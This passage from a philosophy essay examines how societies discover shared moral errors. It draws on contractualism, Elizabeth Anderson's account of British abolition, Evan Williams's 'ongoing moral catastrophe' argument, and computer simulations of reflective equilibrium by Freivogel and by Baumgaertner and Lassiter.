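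Animals can't agree to principles or argue about them. Scanlon suggests that his theory could cover only what people owe to each other, leaving room for other duties to animals, or that human trustees could raise objections on animals' behalf. Utilitarians reject both answers because they think the dog's suffering is enough to make torturing it wrong. Contractualists reply that our duties to other people are distinctive because we can justify ourselves to them, which we can't meaningfully do with a dog.

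Suppose nearly everyone is badly mistaken about how farmers may treat hens. If contractualism covers only duties between people, we can't use it to identify the mistake. A trustee could object on the hens' behalf, but people would first have to decide that hens need one, and those who share the mistake may see no reason to appoint her.

Future people are easier to include in some cases. If engineers plan a power plant that will leak radiation in two hundred years, we can ask whether the people living nearby could reasonably object, even though none of them exists yet. Including future people is harder when our choices also determine who will exist. Derek Parfit imagined a woman, Mary, who can conceive a child now or wait a few months. If she doesn't wait, her child will have serious ailments but a life worth living. If she waits, she will have a different, healthy child. It seems wrong not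 to wait, but the child with ailments would otherwise never have existed, and the healthy child never will. Some contractualists reply that by not waiting, Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be. Corey Katz argues that the child she has could reasonably find her choice justifiable, so Scanlon's theory doesn't solve the problem on its own terms.

Some disabled people may also be left out. Rawls based equality on two abilities, to form a conception of a good life and to have a sense of justice, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may have neither. *A Theory of Justice* set disability aside, and he later listed it among the "problems of extension", to be taken up once the main theory was in place. That order seems risky because, if the parties choose principles for people who can all cooperate and argue, the main institutions may already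 have been designed without those who can't.

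## The case that errors are exposed by those left out of the agreement

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks that the people a society leaves out are usually the ones who expose its moral mistakes, by resisting as well as by arguing. Scanlon would have the caste villagers work out what a carrier could reasonably object to, but Anderson would expect them to do this badly. She would want to know what happens when the carriers refuse to work.

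Anderson is a pragmatist in the tradition of the American philosopher John Dewey, who wanted people to test moral rules roughly as scientists test hypotheses, by living under them and looking at the results. She also accepts contractualism in a broad sense. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes moral inquiry as finding out "what we can will together". She thinks this is partly an empirical question, and that philosophers are poorly placed to settle it because they are a small, unrepresentative group.

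Anyone who says that a society has made moral progress seems to assume that her own values are correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) tries to avoid this assumption by judging how the change came about. If people changed their norms through a learning process, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes: reducing bias and trying out new ways of living.

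### Power as a common cause of error

In Anderson's view, people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. Agnes Tam, a philosopher who disagrees with Anderson about British abolition, explains how this happens. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, when a moral belief conflicts with a selfish desire, people distort the facts or the principle until the obligation seems weaker, often without noticing. Members of a ruling group want many of the same things, so they tend to distort the facts in the same direction. Power is therefore a source of shared error, like the ten doctors' textbook, but a ruling group, unlike the doctors, has something to lose by correcting its error.

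Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who held that slavery violated universal human rights but wanted emancipation to take decades. He imagined freed slaves forming mobs and taking revenge. He also imagined that their former masters, some of whom had raped and murdered slaves, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. But he argued that women should have all their rights immediately.

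Condorcet's two judgments conflict, and he already held the principle that shows it. A defender of reflective equilibrium could cite this case as support, because Anderson found the bias by comparing one of his judgments with another. But Condorcet doesn't seem to have made the comparison himself, even though he was brilliant and cared about slavery.

In her 2015 lecture "Moral Bias and Corrective Practices", Anderson argues that philosophical argument did little to correct American defenders of slavery. Appeals to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what these principles required in practice. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, since white abolitionists shared authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents.

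Slaveholders claimed, for instance, that their slaves were better off than poor workers in the North. Anderson answers that slaves kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. The enslaved people produced this evidence themselves, at great risk, whereas in the valley a surveyor had to gather the evidence against the council.

Anderson calls this kind of action contention. It includes petitions, strikes, boycotts, escapes and anything else people do to reject a rule and disrupt its normal operation. She thinks contention does two things that discussion alone can't. It makes powerful people listen, because they can no longer carry on as usual, and it lets oppressed people demonstrate their interests and abilities. When black soldiers fought in wars, for example, it became harder to maintain that black people were unfit for freedom. The white allies of black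 abolitionists often saw slavery mainly as cruelty and offered pity and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights.

Anderson compares these practices to double-blind trials, which make medical conclusions more reliable without guaranteeing that they are true. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a double-blind trial removes a researcher's bias whether he hopes the drug will work or fail, while a mass movement pushes in whatever direction its members want. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a short discussion of Anderson's work, points out that movements can be reactionary too. Anderson can reply that she gives weight to resistance against people with unaccountable power, and that observers can often see who has that power without first deciding who is right. For example, a master can sell his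 slave, but the slave can't sell him. The rule is much less helpful in a dispute between two groups that can each hurt the other.

Slaveholders also refused to accept abolition. If mass rejection of slavery shows that people can't will it together, the slaveholders' refusal seems to show the same about abolition. Anderson's theory of bias gives her a reason to discount that refusal, since slaveholders were used to imposing their wishes. Rawls excluded judges who stood to gain from a decision. Anderson is just as suspicious of people with a stake when they hold power, but she thinks a society particularly needs to hear from those who are losing.

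Philip Kitcher, another philosopher influenced by Dewey, gives a related account in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021). He thinks people invented morality to deal with problems of living together and make progress by solving those problems, so progress can be judged without measuring the distance to a moral truth. To decide whether something is a problem, he asks what everyone affected would conclude if they discussed it using the best available facts and tried to understand each other. This is close to Habermas's ideal discussion. Kitcher also worries that past progress has depended heavily on luck, and wants societies to look for complaints that they are ignoring.

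### What Britain agreed on before the campaign

European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Between 10 and 15 per cent died on the voyage, and at least as many died within a year of arriving.

Many Britons who accepted slavery did not think it was good. According to *Abolitionist Ideas*, a podcast episode with the historian John Coffey, people in Britain around 1700 would call slavery a moral evil, but hardly anyone thought they could get rid of it. Most of those who considered the slave trade at all during the eighteenth century saw it as unalterable, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). Others defended it as regrettable but necessary for commerce.

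The most widespread error may have been the belief that nobody could do anything about slavery. Such a belief is hard to correct, because people rarely examine a practice they think they can't change.

Some people felt no unease about the slave trade. John Newton, who later became an Anglican priest and wrote "Amazing Grace", was already deeply religious when he captained slave ships. According to the University of Bath's discussion, he had no moral scruples about it at the time. He came to look back on it with horror after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade.

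The arguments against slavery were much older than the campaign. The Open University mentions calls for abolition by the French political thinker Jean Bodin in the 1570s and the Portuguese priest Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, although most philosophers still took slavery for granted. It credits the American Quaker John Woolman and his fellow Quakers with the first organised and principled critique.

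### What the campaign added

In 1772 an English court ruled that the owner of James Somerset, an enslaved man, could not remove him from England by force. The owner had wanted to ship him to Jamaica. The ruling did not stop British ships from carrying slaves. Fifteen years later Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society in London to end the trade, and William Wilberforce became its main spokesman in Parliament.

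The campaigners told the public what happened on the ships and plantations. Clarkson collected evidence from sailors, and Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an account of his life in 1789. Few of their readers had ever seen a slave ship, but someone who vaguely disapproved of slavery could now picture a particular man in chains.

Petitions showed Parliament how many people objected, including many who had no vote. The largest drive before 1807, in 1792, gathered roughly 400,000 signatures. Tam writes that millions signed, which is probably right only if one includes later petitions. Campaigners also organised a boycott of sugar grown by slaves, which drew in people from different classes and churches. The boycott let families act against slavery at home, which must have made the trade seem less inevitable.

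The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade, but only gradually, and the Lords let the matter drop. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Slavery continued in the colonies until a further law in 1833. Under that law, the government paid owners £20 million and the freed people nothing, and most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

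Enslaved people had meanwhile been fighting for their freedom. A revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to Haiti's independence in 1804, and a large revolt in Jamaica began at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. The revolts made it very hard to claim that slaves were content, and they made slavery more dangerous and expensive to maintain. But where an abolitionist could see people who wanted freedom enough to die for it, a planter could see the mobs that Condorcet had imagined.

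People also had to interpret the results of emancipation. Freed people in the colonies often grew food for their families instead of sugar, and refused to work the hours that planters wanted. White observers, including some abolitionists, took this as a sign that they weren't ready for freedom. Anderson thinks that the freed people were recovering from injuries, feeding themselves and enjoying family life, and that by avoiding a boss they were living up to an ideal of independence that whites also professed.

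For this reason Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, wants everyone affected to take part in designing and interpreting such experiments. This is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with science. If planters may decide that falling sugar output means failure, the experiment will confirm what they already believed. Britain's experiment also began after Parliament had decided to free the slaves, so its results can't explain that decision. They are more relevant to whether later generations were right to approve of it.

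### Disputes about the causes

Historians disagree about why the campaign began when it did and why it succeeded. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes its start in the late 1780s to conditions created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. His book *Moral Capital* argues that the war made Britons and Americans quarrel over who really stood for liberty, so opposing slavery became a way to claim moral standing. Gilman (2013) studies the sermons, hymns and prayers of evangelical Anglicans, including Wilberforce and Newton, and finds the doctrine of Atonement at the centre of their case for abolition. The Open University emphasises ideas of free trade and free labour.

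The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery ended largely because it had stopped serving British economic interests. Seymour Drescher and others replied that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Tam sides with Drescher and considers it widely accepted that neither economic interest nor political expediency explains the ban.

Anderson could accept several of these causes, but Tam's own explanation is harder to fit into her account. Tam argues that the movement was neither democratic in Anderson's sense nor mainly about morality. The founders, petitioners and boycotters were mostly white Britons, who represented enslaved people without giving them an equal chance to speak. Many Britons arguably already knew that slavery was wrong. They tolerated it because supporting the trade was expected of them as Britons, until abolitionists persuaded them that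 British honour required ending it.

If Tam is right, abolition is a poor test of how people discover moral mistakes, since the British mostly needed a reason to act on what they already knew. Her account fits the people who called slavery an evil in 1700, but not Newton, whose conscience was clear, or anyone who believed that slaves were content. She also looks only at Britain, which leaves out the revolts. Enslaved people in Jamaica had no equal voice in the campaign, but nobody in London could ignore them in 1832.

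Brown's work suggests another problem for the idea that resistance reliably exposes moral error. In a podcast interview with him, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that no moral campaign against it was lasting and successful before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements. Instead, slaves resisted for thousands of years before a society concluded that slavery should end everywhere. Resistance may be necessary in such cases, but something else has to make the powerful unable or unwilling to crush it and forget about it.

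### Was this reflective equilibrium working slowly?

On one reading, British abolition is what defenders of wide reflective equilibrium would expect. People began with a general belief in liberty and a tolerance of slavery. Testimony and revolts gave them new facts, boycotts and meetings gave them new experiences, and they gave up their tolerance of slavery because it no longer fitted. Daniels always allowed background theories and facts to overturn considered judgments, and DePaul and Knight gave experience a large role. A petition can bring a conflict between beliefs to someone's attention, even though it can't make those beliefs more coherent. On this reading, Anderson explains how people come to have the facts and experiences they reflect on, and reflective equilibrium explains why their new belief was justified.

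John Woolman's work is probably the best evidence that powerful people can correct their own moral errors. He travelled among Quakers who owned slaves and tried to persuade them in conversation, and in 1776 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia required its members to give up slaveholding. Some slaveholders changed without a slave revolt, largely in response to appeals to beliefs they already held. But the Quakers were a small group with unusual discipline, and they could expel members who refused, so even this case involved some pressure.

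On the other reading, reflection did little until other people forced a decision. The main arguments against slavery had been available since Bodin, but few people acted on them for two centuries. West Indian planters knew more about plantations than any reader of Equiano did, yet as a group they resisted abolition until Parliament outvoted them and paid them. If new information had been the main cause of the change, one would expect the planters to have changed their minds first.

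Both readings can be partly right because they answer different questions. Anderson makes a good case about what causes people to change their minds, but she has much weaker evidence that reflective equilibrium is wrong about what justifies the change. Anyone who thinks the escapes refuted the slaveholders has to connect the escapes to a judgment about what matters, for instance that a person's own view of her life counts for more than her owner's view of it. Reflective equilibrium can describe that step, but nothing in it makes planters listen, and a method for correcting shared errors isn't much use to people who don't want to apply it.

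A more obvious limit of Anderson's approach is that some victims, such as hens and future people, can't organise. Societies have nevertheless passed laws to protect animals and young children, so mass resistance by the victims can't be the only way to correct such errors. The caste village presents a similar difficulty, since the carriers believe they deserve their position and don't resist. Anderson would presumably ask whether they had ever been free to object, which is a good question, but someone other than the carriers would have to raise it.

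### Opening reflective equilibrium to the public

If philosophers' judgments reflect their position in society, an obvious remedy is to let other people contribute. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tried this in *Disadvantage* (2007), calling the approach public reflective equilibrium. They interviewed people who had experienced disadvantage and professionals who worked with them, and asked both groups to comment on the book's theory.

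Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, sympathises with the aim but thinks Wolff and de-Shalit ask too much of the public. In their version, both the philosopher and the public supply principles as well as judgments about cases, and it is unclear how to combine them all. Many people have no worked-out principles on the questions philosophers discuss, and people's views in the abstract may differ from their views about particular cases. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people deny in the abstract that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when they consider a concrete case, they tend to say that the more talented person deserves more.

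Baderin also finds that Wolff and de-Shalit did not do what they had described. They added one item, the ability to communicate in the local language, to their list of what people need because their interviewees stressed it, but more often they reinterpreted what people said to fit categories they had already chosen. This is a serious failing if the purpose is to find mistakes, because an interviewee can correct a theory only if the interviewer is willing to change it.

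The political philosopher David Miller uses evidence about public opinion, such as surveys, to find the general principles people hold, and gives less weight to their reactions to particular cases. Baderin recommends instead asking the public for judgments about cases and leaving the philosopher to propose principles and fit them together with the judgments.

Baderin's main reason is that Rawls's ban on consciously applying principles doesn't go far enough. A philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years may be influenced by it when judging cases without realising, a problem that people who have never heard of the theory don't have. She borrows a comparison with scientists who give their observations to independent coders so that nobody hoping for a particular result classifies them.

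She also suggests that researchers exclude participants who misunderstand a case or can't accept its assumptions. For example, someone may refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they doubt that he would stop the trolley. If answers vary with social class, she thinks researchers should suspect self-interest. When people disagree about a case, she would start from the majority judgment but give it less weight the more they disagree.

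This should help with errors peculiar to philosophers, but it does much less about errors the public shares. A survey of Britain in 1750 would have gathered thousands of judgments uninfluenced by moral theory, and most respondents would probably have accepted the slave trade. Starting from the majority view makes things worse for small groups. If carriers make up a tenth of the village and only they object to the caste rule, the survey will show 90 per cent support for it.

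Researchers could compare the answers of people burdened by a rule with everyone else's, and Baderin's advice about social class is a step toward this. Wolff and de-Shalit went further by choosing interviewees who had experienced disadvantage. Baderin sets that feature aside, but it may be the most valuable part of their work for finding shared errors. Even so, interviewees depend on a researcher to invite them and take their answers seriously, while slaves who escaped showed their objection without being included in a sample.

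### Is a grave mistake going on now?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that his own society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large in scale, and if responsibility for it is widespread. He has in mind wrongs with roughly a million victims a year. He offers two arguments but doesn't identify the wrong in either.

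Williams argues inductively from history. Nearly every past society practised oppressive discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners, and many of the people involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Present-day Americans are in much the same position, so they probably have major blind spots too. Williams adds that a generation without blind spots would probably have been raised by people who had very few, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

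One objection is that Williams counts past errors by present standards, which may be wrong themselves. A commenter on *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a blog post about the paper, presses this objection, denying that there is any one true standpoint from which to judge. For a moral realist, though, the objection does little to weaken the argument. If present standards are roughly right, history is full of catastrophes and the induction holds. If they are badly wrong, people today are already making moral mistakes, though not necessarily catastrophic ones. Williams assumes realism, but many constructivists could accept a version of his argument, since they also think that a whole society can be wrong.

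A better objection is that far more people can now vote, publish and organise than in past societies. If Anderson is right about how errors come to light, this should make some errors less likely to last, especially those whose victims can use these freedoms. This argument gives little reassurance about animals, future people, or prisoners who have lost the vote.

The disjunctive argument relies on the number of ways to go wrong. A society might be mistaken about who matters morally, about what harms them, or about how much it owes to strangers. Sometimes there are dangers on both sides, since a country can fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants. Williams supposes that someone is 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophic. If the fifteen are independent, the probability that none is catastrophic is

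0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

which leaves a 54 per cent chance that at least one is.

The result depends heavily on the numbers Williams chose. With 99 per cent confidence in each practice, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 14 per cent. The result also depends on the errors being independent. If all fifteen had the same cause, so that they occurred together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be only 5 per cent. At the other extreme, if no two could occur together, the chance would be 15 × 5 = 75 per cent. Williams notes that some possible errors do exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, and he considers his figures conservative.

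Mistakes about animals, foreigners and future people could all come from one habit of discounting those who are far away or unlike us. If so, a catastrophe would be somewhat less likely than Williams's calculation suggests, but considerably worse if it occurred. The calculation also assumes that people's confidence in their moral beliefs is accurate. A Briton in 1700 might have been 99 per cent sure that the slave trade was tolerable, or might never have thought to list it as a moral question.

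Williams doesn't think people can avoid every practice that might be wrong, because avoiding one possible error often risks its opposite. He wants societies to learn faster and stay flexible enough to change. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

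Williams and Anderson would probably agree about such laws, but they differ on who should do the learning. Williams suggests that it might be worth concentrating education on the most talented children if this would speed up intellectual progress. Anderson's history of abolition gives a reason to worry about that, because Condorcet was about as talented as anyone in France and still wanted the slaves to wait for their freedom.

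## Whether reflection brings judges to the same view

Nobody has watched a whole society carry out wide reflection, so philosophers have mostly had to guess whether it would bring people to the same view. If everyone who reflected properly reached the same view wherever they started, a shared prejudice like the valley people's about hill people would have no effect on their final view. The prejudice is much more likely to survive if people's final views depend heavily on their starting ones. Recently, a few philosophers have written the method as a computer program, which they can run thousands of times.

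### A score for sets of beliefs

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) designed a model in which a simulated agent considers a fixed list of sentences about some topic. She can accept a sentence, reject it or leave it open, and the views she takes are her commitments. Her theory is a set of sentences from the list that she uses as principles. A fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. Her theory must be consistent, but her commitments may contain contradictions that become apparent only through the arguments. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation.

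The agent tries to get the highest score she can on

Z = aA × Account + aS × Systematicity + aF × Faithfulness,

where the weights aA, aS and aF add up to 1. Account is high when her theory implies what she accepts and little else. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is high when she has kept the commitments she started with, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. Each of these is 1 minus the square of a fraction:

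- For Account, the fraction is the number of mismatches divided by the number of sentences on the list (not counting negations). A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply is one mismatch. If the theory implies something on which she has no view, that counts as 0.3.
- For Systematicity, it is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
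- For Faithfulness, it is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list.

Because of the squaring, small departures cost very little and large ones cost a lot.

The agent first chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments. Then she holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score best with it. She alternates until neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that her score never falls and that she always stops. She is in what they call full equilibrium if no other combination would score higher, given her start, and her theory implies exactly what she accepts. (Rawls's "full" equilibrium is different, because it describes a whole society.)

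### Which trolley judgment goes

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- **Judge:** a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters.
- **Switch:** a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- **Bridge:** a bystander must not push a man off a bridge in front of the trolley to save the five.
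- **Principle:** a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Suppose Leila initially accepts Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Principle. Principle implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. The weights are 0.55 for Account, 0.35 for Systematicity and 0.10 for Faithfulness.

Leila's best first theory is Principle alone. It contradicts one of her commitments, which counts as 1 mismatch, and she has no view on Principle itself, which counts as 0.3. That makes 1.3 mismatches on a list of four, so Account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Using her three judgments as three separate principles would fit them better, but it would score badly on Systematicity because those principles imply hardly anything beyond themselves.

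She then adjusts her commitments to fit the theory. She accepts Principle, which lowers none of her scores. If she also keeps Switch, Account is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. Reversing Switch raises Account to 1 and lowers Faithfulness from 1 to 0.9375. The gain and the loss are equal before weighting, but Account has five and a half times the weight of Faithfulness, so she reverses Switch and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley.

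| Leila's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle as theory, commitments unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Principle as theory, Principle accepted and Switch reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Three judgments as three principles, Principle rejected | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

Many people feel much surer about Switch than about Principle, but Leila can't take this into account because all her commitments count equally. Beisbart and colleagues say that they could easily add degrees of commitment and left them out to keep the model simple. Freivogel points out in his doctoral thesis, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), that the model also favours theories with only one principle, because they get the highest score for Systematicity however little they imply. Once Leila has adopted Principle, she gives up Switch only because Account is weighted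 more heavily than Faithfulness.

### One start, two destinations

Leila's starting point leads to one result, but others lead to several. Beisbart and colleagues describe an agent with five commitments and two candidate principles that contradict each other. Each principle implies three of her commitments, contradicts a fourth and has no bearing on the fifth. The two principles fit equally well, so the program chooses between them at random. Whichever it picks, the agent revises her commitments to match and ends in full equilibrium. The two possible results differ on both principles and on two of her five original commitments.

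If she had started by rejecting one of those two judgments instead of accepting it, there would have been no tie and she could have reached only one of the results. This is a small example of path dependence, where the result depends on choices made along the way as well as on the starting point.

### Twenty-six thousand starts

Freivogel wanted to know how common such splits are, and whether agents who start with different commitments end up with more similar ones. He generated 13,000 artificial topics, each with seven sentences and between five and eight random arguments. The sentences have no content, so a topic is only a pattern of implications. He gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments, 26,000 in all, and used the same weights as in the trolley example.

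Just over half of the starts, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77 per cent) led to only one. To measure convergence between people, Freivogel took the 2,444 pairs in which each agent could reach exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 pairs (27 per cent), both agents reached the same one.

He considers 27 per cent respectable for random starts. That seems fair, since his other simulations found about 22 possible end points in a typical topic, and two agents choosing among 22 at random would pick the same one less than 5 per cent of the time. The real chance rate is probably higher, because some end points attract more starts than others. But he expects the share to fall with more than two people, and he thinks realistic topics would produce many more ties. One detailed application of the method, to justifying a precautionary principle, involves over a hundred sentences.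 He concludes that defenders should stop expecting a unique result.

He then tried a weaker standard, under which two agents are compatible if they could combine their commitments without contradiction, even if one has views where the other has none. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Most pairs that started compatible stayed so, and 27 per cent of those that started incompatible became compatible.

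However, the starting figure is so low partly because random commitments often contain hidden contradictions, and an agent who contradicts herself can't be compatible with anyone. Agents in full equilibrium have no such contradictions, so some of the rise comes from agents making their own beliefs consistent rather than moving towards each other. Freivogel also measured how similar two agents' commitments were, sentence by sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hidden contradictions don't distort this measure in the same way, and the average rose only from 0.46 to 0.57.

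Lastly, he tested the accusation that with reflective equilibrium "anything goes". He took thirty topics and ran the program from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In the median topic, 870 starting points led to full equilibrium, and between them they led to just 22 different end points. That is a large reduction. Yet in all thirty topics, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and so did its negation. Reflection greatly reduced the number of positions an agent could end up with, but it did not exclude a single claim. (A single starting point almost never led to such a spread. It happened in 8 of 30,879 cases.)

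If real moral topics behave like these random ones, one equilibrium will include the claim that the council may rule the hills and another will include its denial. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that every full equilibrium can be reached from some starting point. One such starting point is the equilibrium's own commitments, since a person who begins there already has a theory that fits them perfectly. A community whose prejudice fits well with everything else it believes can therefore follow the procedure correctly and change nothing.

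Freivogel replies that real people would not stop there. If they found that others had reached drastically different conclusions, they should suspect that something had gone wrong and reflect further. This is a sensible answer where people can see that others disagree, but it doesn't help the valley elder, who knows nobody with a different view.

### Where the agreement comes from

The amount of agreement depends on the weights. Freivogel repeated the comparison with four other settings. When Systematicity had the most weight (0.55), 34 per cent of pairs reached the same equilibrium and 57 per cent of final pairs were compatible. When Systematicity had a weight of 0.10 and Faithfulness had 0.44, the figures fell to 15 and 23 per cent. He suggests that agents agree more because they look for simple theories that imply a lot, and there are few such theories.

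This is probably right, and he is fair to complain that critics of the method often ignore this preference. But it also means that much of the agreement comes from the shared preference. Two agents who both like simple theories will tend to end up closer together whether or not those theories are correct.

Freivogel chose his main weights because they tended to bring agents to full equilibrium. In his thesis, he ran the program with hundreds of weightings and looked at the end points with the highest possible score. On average, 74 per cent of these were full equilibria when Account had more weight than Faithfulness, and 13 per cent otherwise. His encouraging results therefore describe people who care more about a good fit than about their original beliefs, which may well not be true of the valley elder.

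### Ten agents who meet one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, use a different model and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks up a new thought experiment, and adjust a single rule as they go.

Suppose two nurses, Ruth and Tom, decide which patients may skip the queue. They consider whether a patient is in severe pain, is getting worse, is a child, and came by ambulance. Each nurse's rule consists of a model patient and a tolerance, which is the number of these features on which another patient may differ from the model and still skip the queue. Both nurses start with the same model patient, a child in severe pain who is getting worse and did not come by ambulance, and both allow one difference.

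A child now arrives by ambulance, getting worse but not in severe pain. She differs from the model patient in two ways, so under the rule she must wait, but both nurses feel she should go ahead. Each of them makes the smallest change to the model patient that would allow her to go ahead. Ruth's new model patient is not in severe pain, while Tom's comes by ambulance.

The next patient is a man who came by ambulance, in severe pain and getting worse. Neither nurse has an intuition about him, so each applies their own rules. Tom would send him ahead because he differs from Tom's model patient in one way, but Ruth would make him wait because he differs from hers in three.

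The nurses started with the same rule, had the same intuitions and saw the same patients in the same order. They still disagree, because there were two equally small ways to repair the rule. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, an agent never reopens a case, so the disagreement is permanent and also limits how each nurse can later change their rule.

The actual simulations have ten agents and five features, which makes 32 possible cases. When an agent's intuition conflicts with her rule, she has four options:

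- change the model case;
- change the tolerance;
- suppress the intuition and follow the rule;
- postpone the case, in which case she loses the intuition and follows the rule when it comes up again.

In some runs the agents nearly always change the model case, in others they nearly always change the tolerance, and in others they choose among the options at random. Every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium eventually. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many different equilibria the ten agents reach, from one if they all agree to ten if no two do.

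When the agents started with different rules, the average was close to ten. Starting with the same rule reduced their disagreement a good deal, but they still drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had intuitions about more of the cases. This is because an intuition that conflicts with the rule forces an agent to choose a repair, and each agent may choose a different one.

Agents who preferred to change their tolerance scattered less, because only four tolerance levels were available. But a run of cases they wanted to reject could make them so strict that they ended up accepting nothing.

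The ten agents came close to agreement only when they shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of cases they had intuitions about, and the order in which they met the cases. Even sharing all of these did not guarantee a single equilibrium, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that real people ever share so much. They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that agents were inclined to accept a case only if it had a certain key feature. This helped when agents had intuitions about a small share of the cases, but made no difference when the share was above about a tenth.

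Kelly and McGrath had argued that people may fail to converge because they start from different judgments, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results suggest that this can happen even when people start from the same judgments.

Disagreement after reflection may help a little when judges share a mistake. If ten doctors with the same prejudice reflected separately and reached different rules, they would at least have something to argue about. But their disagreement would come from arbitrary choices rather than new evidence, and all ten rules might still rank women too low.

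### Why the two models seem to disagree

Freivogel says that reflection promotes agreement, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that agents left to themselves tend to diverge. They differ partly because they measure agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many agents reach exactly the same equilibrium, and nearly three-quarters of Freivogel's pairs also failed to do that. His more favorable results concern partial agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter did check whether their agents had come close to agreeing, and found that the agents' rules usually did not overlap much.

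The two studies also start their agents in different positions. Freivogel's agents begin with random commitments that nearly always clash, so they can move much closer together. In most of the runs that Baumgaertner and Lassiter report in detail, the agents begin with the same rule, so they can only stay together or drift apart.

The procedures differ as well. An agent in Freivogel's simulations looks at every possible theory before choosing one, so the order in which she considers them can't affect her choice. Her results can vary only when theories tie. She also prefers simple theories with many consequences, which rules out most of the options. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have no such preference. Ruth's rule is as simple as Tom's, so simplicity gives neither nurse a reason to switch.

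Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing the two models directly, because the models represent different ideas of what reflection is. Real people seem to fall somewhere between them. Nobody can survey every possible moral theory, and people meet cases one at a time, but they also change their minds about old cases. For example, Ruth might hear about Tom's decision and realise she had been wrong to keep the man waiting.

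The ban on reopening cases is probably the weakest part of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model. They defend it as a simplification that makes equilibrium easier to reach, and argue that real agents will do no better than idealised ones. That is plausible for one person reaching her own equilibrium, but much less so for agreement between people, since the ban turns early accidents into permanent differences. Reflective equilibrium is also supposed to let people give up any judgment, including old ones.

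### Agents who never meet

Neither model lets agents talk to each other. Freivogel leaves open whether interaction would produce more consensus or more polarisation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would reach a common equilibrium more quickly and reliably, and that influential agents intervening would reduce the number of different equilibria. One of their examples is legal precedent, which requires judges to rule consistently with earlier decisions on the same subject. Another is a philosophy teacher who nudges students towards the same answer by telling them which analysis of a thought experiment is most widely accepted.

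These would very likely lead people to agree, but they could also spread a mistake. If the first judge to hear a dispute between the valley and the hills rules for the valley out of prejudice, precedent gives later judges a reason to do the same, even if they don't share the prejudice. The students may agree with their teacher only because she told them what most philosophers think. Simulated agents that talk to one another could therefore converge strongly without showing whether they had corrected or copied one another.

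### Getting rid of bad starting beliefs

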